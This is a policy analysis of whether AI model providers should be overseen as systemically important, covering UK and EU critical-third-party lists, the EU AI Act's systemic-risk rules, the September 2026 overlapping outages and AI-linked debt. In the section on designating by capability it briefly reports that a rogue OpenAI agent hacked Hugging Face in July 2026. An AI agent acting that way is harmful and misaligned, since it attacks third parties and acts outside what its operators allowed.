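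A designated company must identify and manage the risks to its critical services, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can collect information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules. Banks remain responsible for choosing their suppliers and for having a plan if one fails.

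### Where AI companies stand

Neither the EU's first list nor the UK's list includes a company whose main business is developing foundation models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Main business | EU list, November 2025 | UK list, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services | none |
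| Business and financial software | FIS, SAP | BlackRock (Aladdin), Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion | none |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange | none |
| Market data | Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk | Bloomberg |

Some companies on the lists, including Google, develop AI models. But the ESAs and the Treasury both named Google's cloud subsidiary, which financial firms use for many things besides AI.

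Whether regulators oversee the supplier of an AI model can depend on where the customer buys it, because some cloud companies that they oversee also sell access to other developers' models. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models on its cloud, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's. If a French insurer uses Claude through Amazon to assess claims, its contract is with Amazon, and its register records Amazon as the supplier. The contract adds to Amazon's share under DORA, and Amazon's overseer can examine how Amazon manages the service and its subcontractors. If the insurer sends the same claims to the same model through Anthropic's own API, its contract is with Anthropic, which nobody has designated.

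The route through the cloud also has limits. A cloud company can keep its servers running, but it does not decide when the developer changes or retires a model. In the UK, the regulators would cover the model service only if they considered it material. DORA offers a more direct route, because the ESAs could in principle designate a developer as a subcontractor if several cloud companies resold its models for critical functions.

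There are two plausible reasons why no specialist developer has made either list. Financial firms may not yet use models for enough important work. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that, on the evidence so far, firms had not adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk, though she expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". Or much of the dependence may already exist but be recorded under the name of a cloud company. The lists alone don't show which reason is correct. The second would be more worrying, because regulators would then underestimate how many firms rely on the same developer.

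### The Treasury Committee's recommendation

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the report of its *AI in financial services* (2025) inquiry on 20 January 2026. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. When the report came out, the regime for critical third parties had existed for more than a year, but the Treasury had not used it.

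In its reply that April, the Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It did not promise to include an AI provider. *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label and pointed out that existing rules already cover AI. Breeden's letter stated that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability.

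Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, told Computer Weekly (*Finance regulators to address AI risks*) that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". In July, when she welcomed the four cloud designations, she said only that "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms, HSF Kramer reported. Her committee had wanted the AI providers on the list by December. By early December 2026 the Treasury had carried out the part of the recommendation about cloud companies, but the list included no specialist AI developer.

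The Treasury's caution is defensible if Breeden's assessment still holds, since the statute requires a threat to the financial system, and having many customers is not enough. The timetable is a weaker part of the case for caution. A designation generally takes about six months from the regulators' recommendation, so if banks start relying on models for critical work as quickly as Breeden thought possible, the regulators would have to make the recommendation well before the dependence was complete. The statute allows this because it requires only that a disruption to the service could threaten stability.

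### Dependence that no single regulator can see

A provider can be very important to the economy without being important enough in any one sector for that sector's regulator to act. Suppose a model supports important functions at 8% of banks, 8% of insurers, 8% of hospitals and 8% of airlines. The ESAs would not designate the provider, because it falls below 10% among every type of financial firm, and they have no reason to look at hospitals. Its failure would still disrupt all four sectors at once. Many other businesses, such as shops and law firms, have no regulator that tracks their technology suppliers. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review, an independent study that the FCA commissioned, called for closer coordination even within finance, because concentration among model and cloud providers could become a more important source of system-wide risk by 2030.

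Defenders of sector regulation can reply that the harm still happens within particular sectors. Adding 8% of hospitals to 8% of airlines gives a fairly meaningless total, because an hour's delay in an emergency ward is not comparable to an hour's delay at check-in. The health regulator can make sure that wards have a manual procedure, and the aviation regulator can deal with delays at check-in. Other sectors could copy the financial regimes, and regulators can share what they learn. The Treasury may already consult other departments and regulators before it designates a supplier, and the UK and EU financial authorities have an agreement to exchange information. If a cloud company makes its service more reliable for banks, hospitals that use the same data centres will probably benefit too.

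This reply works when the harms in different sectors add up. It works less well when they affect one another, and the substitutability test shows how they could. The ESAs look at whether financial firms have an alternative supplier with enough capacity. Suppose they find that a rival could take on all the banks and insurers that use a failed provider. The hospitals, airlines and retailers that had used the same provider would be trying to move to that rival on the same day. Each sector's regulator could be right that the rival had room for its own firms, even if it did not have room for all of them. Only an authority with figures from every sector could notice the shortage.

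Such an authority would not need the power to designate anyone. It could record which businesses use which providers and pass the totals to the sector regulators, who would still judge how much each function matters. From 18 March 2027, Britain will collect some of this information, but only from financial firms, which will have to report on their third-party suppliers. The regulators will use these reports to help choose which companies to recommend for designation.

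## The case for designating by what a model can do

A model that hardly anyone uses scores close to zero whether a regulator counts dependents across the whole economy or within one sector. Supporters of designating by capability think that counting dependents misses the gravest risks from AI. If a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, one malicious user would be enough to cause a catastrophe, however few businesses used the model's API. But a model that fifty thousand firms use to tidy up their emails could fail without doing much harm.

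A recent incident fits this view. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, and it can do that kind of damage without having any customers. The harm does depend partly on how many people rely on the target, so dependence still matters, but counting OpenAI's customers would not measure dependence on the target.

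Designating by capability also lets regulators act before release, because a developer knows roughly how powerful a model will be before it has any customers. Dependence becomes visible only after customers have built on the model, when it is harder to undo.

### How the EU AI Act defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models are roughly what other writers call foundation models. The phrase "systemic risk" suggests an AI version of the G-SIB list, but the Act's term does not mean systemic importance in the Basel sense. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in a draft paper called *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide the definition in Article 3(65) into three elements:

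1. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to downstream applications and their users.

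The definition therefore treats reach as only one of two ways a risk can affect the market. Suppose 40,000 European companies use an old model to sort invoices and the provider switches it off. The disruption could be large, but it would probably fall outside the definition because it has nothing to do with capabilities that only the best models have.

The code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act has similar priorities. According to Hacker and colleagues, providers that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of service is not one of them. A secondary list of features that make a risk worse includes reach and "asymmetric impact", meaning that a small trigger can cause disproportionate damage, as when a single user builds a weapon.

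The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. None of these duties requires a provider to keep a model available or to warn customers before withdrawing it. Most of the largest providers probably have models that the Act already covers, but these duties would do little to help a customer who lost access at short notice.

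### What 10,000 business users trigger

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also give a model this status by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

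When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in *Annex XIII* (2024). Five describe the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and performance and autonomy. The other two concern its reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

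The presumptions about compute and business users look alike but have very different effects:

| | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| What the Act presumes | High-impact capabilities | High impact on the EU market because of reach |
| Effect on the model's status | Systemic risk, unless the provider successfully contests it | None by itself; it counts towards one of seven criteria |
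| Provider's duty to notify the Commission | Within two weeks | None |
| Role of the Commission | Considers any challenge from the provider | May designate the model but does not have to |

*Art. 52 AI Act* requires providers to notify the Commission only about models that meet the condition on high-impact capabilities. A provider with a million business customers and a modest model can therefore wait for the Commission to act. A small customer base also doesn't protect the provider of a very large model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider can contest the compute presumption only by arguing from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

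The 10,000 threshold is a crude measure of dependence. Even a firm that opened an account and never came back seems to count. The annex does not explain whether a business that reaches a model through a cloud company counts as a registered user of that model. Because the threshold is fixed, more models will pass it as the market grows, even if no provider gains market share.

Many EU enterprises already use AI, so the leading providers probably each have more than 10,000 business customers in the EU. Their newest models probably exceed the compute threshold too. The reach criterion would therefore make the most difference for a cheap or older model that needed less compute to train but has many customers.

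#### Could reach be enough on its own?

The Act is ambiguous about whether a model must have high-impact capabilities to be designated. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111, one of the notes that explain the Act's purpose, mentions significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the same recital starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) requires a link to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that these capabilities are necessary in every case, although they would prefer a broader rule.

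The European Commission says it can designate additional models to capture those with "an impact equivalent to the most advanced models", and it lists the number of users as one criterion. In another answer, about AI agents, it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If the Commission designated a model only because of how many customers it had, the provider could reasonably argue that the decision did not fit the definition.

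As of early December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have designated any model based on its reach. Its research arm published a study of reach as a criterion in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But four months later, an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and gave the systemic-risk criteria a low priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The compute threshold was more pressing because Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

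Since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has concentrated on other matters. Its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, covered the safety and security of general-purpose models and the training data of more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Stan put the evaluation unit's staff at 36, so the unit has little capacity to look for widely used models of ordinary ability.

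The main amendment to the Act so far, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in late July. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibitions, but left the definition of systemic risk, Articles 51 and 52, and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission can still update the annex without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It could raise the threshold of 10,000 business users or clarify who counts as one. It is less clear whether it could add a new criterion, such as how hard a model is to replace, because *Article 52.4* allows it to amend the annex only by "specifying and updating" the existing criteria.

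### Why losing a model differs from losing a bank

The case for designating by capability also rests on the claim that losing a model is fairly harmless compared with losing a bank. The two losses do differ, but some of the differences matter less than they seem to.

When a bank fails, it breaks its promises to pay depositors, bondholders and other banks, and the losses can cause some of them to fail too. Hacker and colleagues quote the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz's definition of systemic risk, which describes this process as a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. When an AI model goes down, its customers temporarily lose access to it, but nobody has defaulted on a debt to them.

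This is a good argument against scoring AI providers on interconnectedness as the Basel Committee does, because all three of its indicators are financial claims. The argument is much weaker against substitutability. The Committee scores custody under substitutability even though clients should still own their securities if a custodian fails. A bankrupt AI provider could also default on its own lenders, and the cross-investments that Bailey warned about could spread the losses. But the size of those losses would depend on how much the provider had borrowed, which may have little to do with how many applications use its models.

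AI providers also have no equivalent of a bank run. Suppose a bank owes depositors €100 million, holds €10 million in cash, and has lent out the rest. Selling the loans in a hurry would raise only €70 million. If all the depositors ask for their money at once, the bank can pay the first €80 million, and those at the back of the queue lose €20 million. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, so a rumour can bring down a bank that would eventually have repaid everyone. Customers of an AI provider have no such reason to hurry, because if half of them leave, the rest get the same service, possibly a little faster.

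The best reply is that a failed provider's customers might rush to its rivals. Computing capacity is limited, so those who moved first would get it, and the surge could slow service for the rivals' existing customers. This is still a weaker mechanism than a bank run, because it takes a real failure to start it and the rivals can turn new customers away. A bank run can start from fear alone, and the bank has to pay depositors who ask for their money.

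The third difference is that AI services usually come back within hours of an outage, whereas financial crises typically unfold over weeks, months or years, as Hacker and colleagues point out. However, a fast failure leaves less time to respond. Supervisors can sometimes arrange the sale of a failing bank over a weekend, but a hospital may get no warning before its model stops working.

An AI outage is also a poor comparison for a bank failure. Banks have outages too, when their apps and cash machines stop working for an afternoon, but the Basel score measures the damage a bank's collapse would cause. The equivalent for an AI provider would be bankruptcy, the permanent withdrawal of a model, or a government order like the one that led to the suspension in June 2026. Such events are rare, but that would not lower a score on the Basel model.

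Hacker and colleagues also note that capital buffers, the standard remedy in banking, are of limited use against cyber risks. More capital would not by itself restore a provider's servers sooner. But regulators can use banking's method of measurement without requiring capital buffers, as DORA already does in part.

### Scholars who find the definition too narrow

Hacker and colleagues think that the Act's drafters made a conceptual mistake when they tied systemic risk to the most advanced models. They describe four ways in which AI could cause systemic harm:

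- One widely adopted model fails.
- Several models fail in step.
- A large online platform with AI built into it creates feedback loops.
- Governments, police forces or financial firms build AI into their work in ways that create structural weaknesses.

None of these requires a frontier model. An older model may even be riskier, because attackers have had longer to study its weaknesses and its developer has shifted its attention to newer models.

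They also object that the Commission's guidelines set no fixed level for high-impact capabilities, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A model could lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor released a better one, even if its customers and their uses of it had not changed. They give GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example, and would prefer a threshold that stays roughly where it was when the Act came into force. A bank's Basel score can also fall because of what other banks do, but only if its share of the activity has shrunk, whereas a model that falls behind on benchmarks may have as many dependents as before.

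The EU had already used a different test, reach, for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, however simple their technology. A platform that loses enough users drops out of the category, but by then it can usually do less harm. Under the AI Act, reach is only one factor that the Commission may weigh.

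Hacker and colleagues don't want to regulate every model. They treat which risks are systemic and which providers should have extra duties as separate questions, and accept that a compute or capability threshold can be a sensible way to spare small companies and focus enforcement. In doing so they concede a good deal to the capability view, since a legislator could accept their definition of systemic risk and still choose to cover only the most advanced models.

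Their evidence is stronger on bad outputs than on lost service. They cite documented cases of disinformation from long-established language models and discrimination by conventional image-recognition models. These cases suggest that a widely used model of ordinary ability can do harm, but neither involves an outage. They also write that older models such as GPT-3 have been integrated into millions of applications, but they give no source for the number.

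One of their arguments could bring dependence under the Act's existing definition of systemic risk. Less advanced models can also help someone build a biological weapon, but the code of practice treats this risk as systemic because the most advanced models help much more. A risk can therefore be "specific" to high-impact capabilities without being exclusive to them. Something similar may be true of losing a service. Customers who use the most advanced model for work that no other model can do have no substitute, while customers of an ordinary model can choose among many. The loss of a frontier model could then be a systemic risk under the Act even if the provider had fewer than 10,000 business users, though the argument would weaken each time a rival caught up.

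## Whether one provider's failure spreads to others

Suppose Bank A fails owing €10 billion to Bank B, and Bank A's creditors eventually recover 40% of their money. Bank B loses €6 billion. If it has €5 billion of equity, it is insolvent too, and its own lenders face losses. If it has €20 billion, the equity absorbs the loss and the failure spreads no further. The Basel indicators for interconnectedness add up debts like this one.

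Most customers of an AI provider have not lent it money, so its problems must spread to them, or to other providers, in some way other than through unpaid loans. The table lists four routes and the closest banking equivalent of each.

| Route | What happens | Nearest equivalent in banking | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | The model stops answering, so applications built on it stop working | Clients of a collapsed custodian or payments bank | A fallback |
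| Shared supplier | Several providers fail together because they rent from the same company | Banks that all hold the same bad assets | Separate suppliers |
| Displaced users | People who lose one service overload another | Depositors moving to another bank, although their money helps the bank that receives it | Spare capacity, or limits on new traffic |
| Debt and shares | Investors in AI companies lose money | Losses passed between banks | Lenders with enough capital |

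### The outage of 3 September 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceX's Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude's problems began at 6:23 Pacific time and Grok's at 6:30, according to status-page times in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic's errors affected its website, its API and its coding tool, Claude Code. Grok failed on the web, on phones, on X and through its API, and parts of it stayed down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

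OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later, at about 7:43, when a routing error began to keep some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17 but later logged a second period of errors. Downdetector, which collects complaints about service outages, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide. By that count it was ChatGPT's largest outage in more than a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. OpenAI listed problems with 15 parts of ChatGPT, including login and search, and four parts of Codex.

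Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several providers, had problems during the same hours and blamed them on the faults at Grok and Claude. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged only a fault with newly created API keys.

News reports give different times for the same outage, mostly because some use the time the fault began and others use the time of the company's first public notice, the fix, or the company's announcement that the incident was over. The table uses the times in CircleID, Xinhua, International Business Times and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

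| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (Pacific time) | 6:23 | 6:30 | 7:43 (routing error begins) or 7:58 (status page) |
| End | 9:16 | 10:05 | 8:17 (fix) or 9:15 (OpenAI declares it over) |
| The company's explanation | An "infrastructure issue" | An outage at the Memphis data centre | A routing error |

International Business Times, relying on the technology site 9to5Google, reported that all three had fully recovered at 12:38 p.m., two and a half hours after the last company reported a fix.

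#### What the companies explained and what they left open

SpaceX gave the clearest explanation, saying that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had failed that morning and that this had taken Grok offline. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reported that the company also apologised, without naming them, to the other businesses that rent computing power from it.

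A failure at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, likely explains Claude's outage, but nobody has confirmed it. Anthropic agreed in May to rent all of the site's capacity in a deal worth billions of dollars, according to ITPro. It also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site could plausibly have disrupted some Claude models and spared others, as happened. But Anthropic never named an outside supplier, and a fault in its own systems could have produced the same pattern.

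OpenAI's routing error has no known connection with Memphis. People at first suspected a cloud or networking company that all three might share, but Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were running normally, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage. Many reports pointed to a failure in Azure East US, one of Microsoft's American cloud regions, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's official incident history.

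The overlap between OpenAI's outage and the others may have been a coincidence. Small faults are very common at OpenAI. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents on the company's public list for July 2026, 19 for August and five for the first three days of September. On many days, some fault at OpenAI would therefore coincide with an outage elsewhere by chance. OpenAI's largest outage in a year is much less likely to do so. If such an outage is equally likely on any day, the chance that it falls on one particular day is about 1 in 365. However, the other outages may have inflated the number of reports about ChatGPT, since people who couldn't use Claude or Grok had a reason to try it and then complain.

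### Loss of service to dependents

Cursor is the simplest case of a failure spreading from provider to customer. It failed because its suppliers failed. If a company like Cursor has a good enough second model to fall back on, the disruption spreads no further, just as Bank B's equity keeps losses from spreading.

Outages spread differently from bank losses in two ways. A bank's equity absorbs part of a loss, so the loss usually shrinks as it passes along the chain, while an application that needs a model for everything it does stops completely when the model is unavailable. However, outages mostly spread in one direction, from provider to customer. Cursor's failure could not bring down Anthropic or another coding tool, whereas two banks that have lent to each other can each damage the other.

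One provider's failure could affect many businesses. Anthropic says it has more than 300,000 business customers, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). On 15 April, Claude's API began returning errors to customers at 14:53 UTC and recovered fully 68 minutes later. The same list includes a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where one zone of the US-EAST-1 data centre region lost power after what CRN calls a "thermal event". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had trouble for roughly seven hours.

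The losses from such interruptions are harder to estimate. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that downtime can quickly lead to lost revenue, lower productivity and delayed decisions, but he gave no figures. Some customers notice very little. In an undated notice posted while Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were all having outages, the University of Iowa's IT department said it had so far seen no direct impact on campus users.

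The best early evidence of a wider economic effect comes from the stock market. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment. Outages begin for technical reasons unrelated to the companies being traded, so any change in trading while ChatGPT is down probably comes from its absence. They found that trading volume fell during outages, and fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would have the most use for a chatbot that can summarise it. Trades also moved prices less, which suggests that well-informed investors in particular were trading less.

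The study shows that an AI company's fault can, within hours, affect a market with which the company has no contract, but it does not show that this causes damage. Investors who waited could trade later, and a market with less trading isn't necessarily unstable. A larger effect would require firms that rely on a model to complete trades or manage their risks and cannot do this by hand when the model stops.

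### A supplier behind the supplier

A shop might buy a customer-service chatbot from a small software company. The software company uses Claude, and Claude runs partly on computers that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The shop has a contract only with the software company, so it may never have heard of the data centre in Memphis that its chatbot depends on. This is nth-party dependence, and it can run through any number of suppliers.

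If a supplier that several AI providers share fails, those providers can go down at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which systems fail together because they share a component, not because one brings down another. Similarly, two banks that have never lent to each other can both fail if they hold the same bad mortgages. The Basel indicators for interconnectedness would not capture this connection because they count only contracts.

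A backup AI provider can offer little protection if it shares a supplier with the main one. Ticong (2026) noted in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching models does little to help when several services fail together. Suppose a firm uses one provider and keeps a second as a backup, and each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a data centre they both rent, the firm will have no model for nearly nine hours a year.

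If the Memphis explanation for Claude is correct, a customer that relied on Claude and kept Grok as its fallback would have been in this position on 3 September. SpaceX both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so rivals with separate models and staff may still share a building.

Financial authorities know about the problem but have little data on it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a layered supply chain for generative AI, in which some global technology companies offer both models and the infrastructure that trains and runs them. Such a company controls computing power, data storage and access to models. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members on how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.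 Many respondents ask financial firms about AI from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how critical it is, use wider supplier data or study concentration further up the chain.

Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* in November 2026 that the Bank had cited outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. But two suppliers are safer than one only if they don't depend on the same third company, and a bank can't check that unless its suppliers tell it. Dai made a similar point to ITPro about the September outage, saying that customers cannot work out how likely it is to happen again if its cause is unclear.

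### Users who move to another provider

With Claude and Grok both down, some users on X guessed that their users had rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's error began 80 minutes after Claude's. OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, fits less well because such an error need not be related to the number of users. Heavy traffic can expose an existing routing fault, but nobody has produced evidence that it did so here. OpenAI did not respond to ITPro before publication.

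In June 2024 ChatGPT went down, Claude's website showed errors, and the AI search service Perplexity displayed a message saying it would be right back. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests. Perplexity is the clearest of these cases of possible spread, but it also offered models from other companies, so its suppliers' problems may have contributed.

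On 10 June 2026 Gemini was down for about seven hours. Reports about Claude climbed on Downdetector, and Anthropic confirmed more than three hours of elevated errors on one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5. AIxploria, a website about AI tools, reported in *Gemini Was Down for 7 Hours Yesterday, Then Claude Fell Too* (2026) that frustrated Gemini users were looking for alternatives at the time, but also that Claude had been having problems nearly every other day that month. At that rate, Claude had roughly an even chance of problems on any given day, even without a Gemini outage. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity all stayed up.

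A depositor who leaves a failing bank brings money that strengthens the next bank's funding, but a user who leaves Claude for ChatGPT brings requests that OpenAI has to answer immediately with the computing power it already has. The important question for this route is therefore whether rivals had room for displaced users, and the three incidents provide little evidence about that.

### How often providers fail together

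In June 2026, Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, published a study of reports from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It covers 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, AWS and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

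The four AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 51, Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

Far more people did complain, but the measure exaggerates the increase for Claude. Claude drew almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, when its user numbers rose sharply, so about 196 of the 471 days were very quiet. The median day is the 236th quietest of the 471, which makes it roughly the 40th quietest of the 275 or so days after the rise. Ookla was in effect comparing Claude's bad days in 2026 with one of its quieter days since July, and reports could fairly easily reach ten times that day's number once Claude had many more users. Without Claude, the total for the first quarter of 2026 is 12, against at most six a year earlier, which is still at least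 double, though the numbers are small.

ChatGPT normally gets so many reports that only a very large outage takes it past ten times its median, the threshold for a disruption day. It therefore had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, although it had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI app in the study. One of those was 2 December 2025, with about 68,000 reports. Its median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which Ookla took as a sign of better reliability. The 68,000 reports cannot be compared with the 340,000 of September 2026, because the first figure covers only the United States and the second covers the whole world.

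Outage reports also measure complaints, not downtime. A user who has hit a usage limit or lost their own internet connection may report an outage when the provider's servers are fine. nocode.tech, a site for people who build software without programming, argues that this matters little to them, because their customers are stuck whatever the reason. That is fair for a customer, but a regulator who wants to know whether a failure spread from one company to another needs to know the cause.

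Ookla's figures allow a rough test of whether failures spread. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 days with a major disruption, and the other three services had only 12 in total. Even if each of those 12 fell on a different one of Claude's 39, Claude was the only one of the four with a major disruption on at least 27 days. If Claude's failures regularly brought down its rivals, by any route, the overlap should have been greater. The test would miss smaller effects, particularly at ChatGPT, where the threshold is so high. It also can't show effects on Cursor and other dependents, which the study did not cover.

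A cloud failure seems more likely to hit several AI services at once than a failure at one AI provider. Ookla pointed to two infrastructure failures in October 2025, at AWS on the 20th and Azure on the 29th, that soon affected AI users. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reported that what looks to a user like a simple outage can begin in the application, the cloud, the login service or the network. Luke Kehoe, who led the study, called AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone" because customers are exposed to both the cloud company's failures and the AI provider's own. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* attributes the increase in outages to rapid growth and more complicated uses of AI as well as cloud failures, so Ookla's count alone isn't enough to determine how much of the increase came from shared suppliers.

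### Debt and shares

AI companies are also linked to one another, and to other people's savings, through loans, bonds and shares. These links are the closest parallel with banking, because a loss on one of them can put its holder in financial trouble too.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* focuses on five "hyperscalers", the technology companies that build most of the data centres for AI: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Until 2025 they could mostly pay for these data centres out of their own income, but now they borrow heavily. They accounted for 3% of outstanding US investment-grade corporate debt, the kind that rating agencies consider fairly safe, at the end of 2025, and for more than 15% of new issues in 2026 up to early May. Barclays expected them to raise $240 billion this way in 2026, compared with the $150–170 billion of senior debt that the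 six largest American banks typically issue in a year.

Issuing bonds on that scale would raise a bank's Basel score, since securities outstanding is one of the three interconnectedness indicators. The indicator would fit a hyperscaler without change. It would fit OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they have raised much of their money from a few large investors, and their bonds matter less than their spending commitments to others.

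Some of that money returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and the developer looks well funded. If the developer then fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer at once. Two banks that have lent to each other have a similar problem, although a bank supervisor can usually see both loans. The Bank of England warned that circular arrangements, together with borrowing that companies keep off their balance sheets, make it difficult for lenders to know how much they could lose.

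Trouble at either SpaceX or Anthropic can affect the other. An outage at Colossus 1 in Memphis can interrupt Anthropic's service, and if Anthropic ran out of money, SpaceX would lose the tenant that has rented the whole data center. The outage would be over in hours, while losing Anthropic could leave SpaceX with an expensive building to fill.

Panic is also less likely with AI debt than with a bank's. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years and pays for buildings, so lenders can't all demand repayment at once, as depositors can. Later, though, companies could still owe money on equipment that no longer earns enough to repay it, because data centres can become outdated when they can't take the newest chips, and the chips inside them may last only a few years.

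#### What a crash could do

Bank of England staff modelled a collapse in confidence in AI. In their scenario, the American stock market falls by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about half of that fall, and lower share prices for about 36%. British banks could cope, since they had already passed stress tests that covered a shock of this size.

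The Bank's scenario starts with investors changing their minds about future profits, not with a service failing. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, which makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares. Many investors could lose a lot of money while every model kept working. Services can also fail without setting off anything like this scenario, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all did on the same morning in September. A provider could score high on service dependence and low on financial exposure, or the reverse, so one score cannot stand in for the other.

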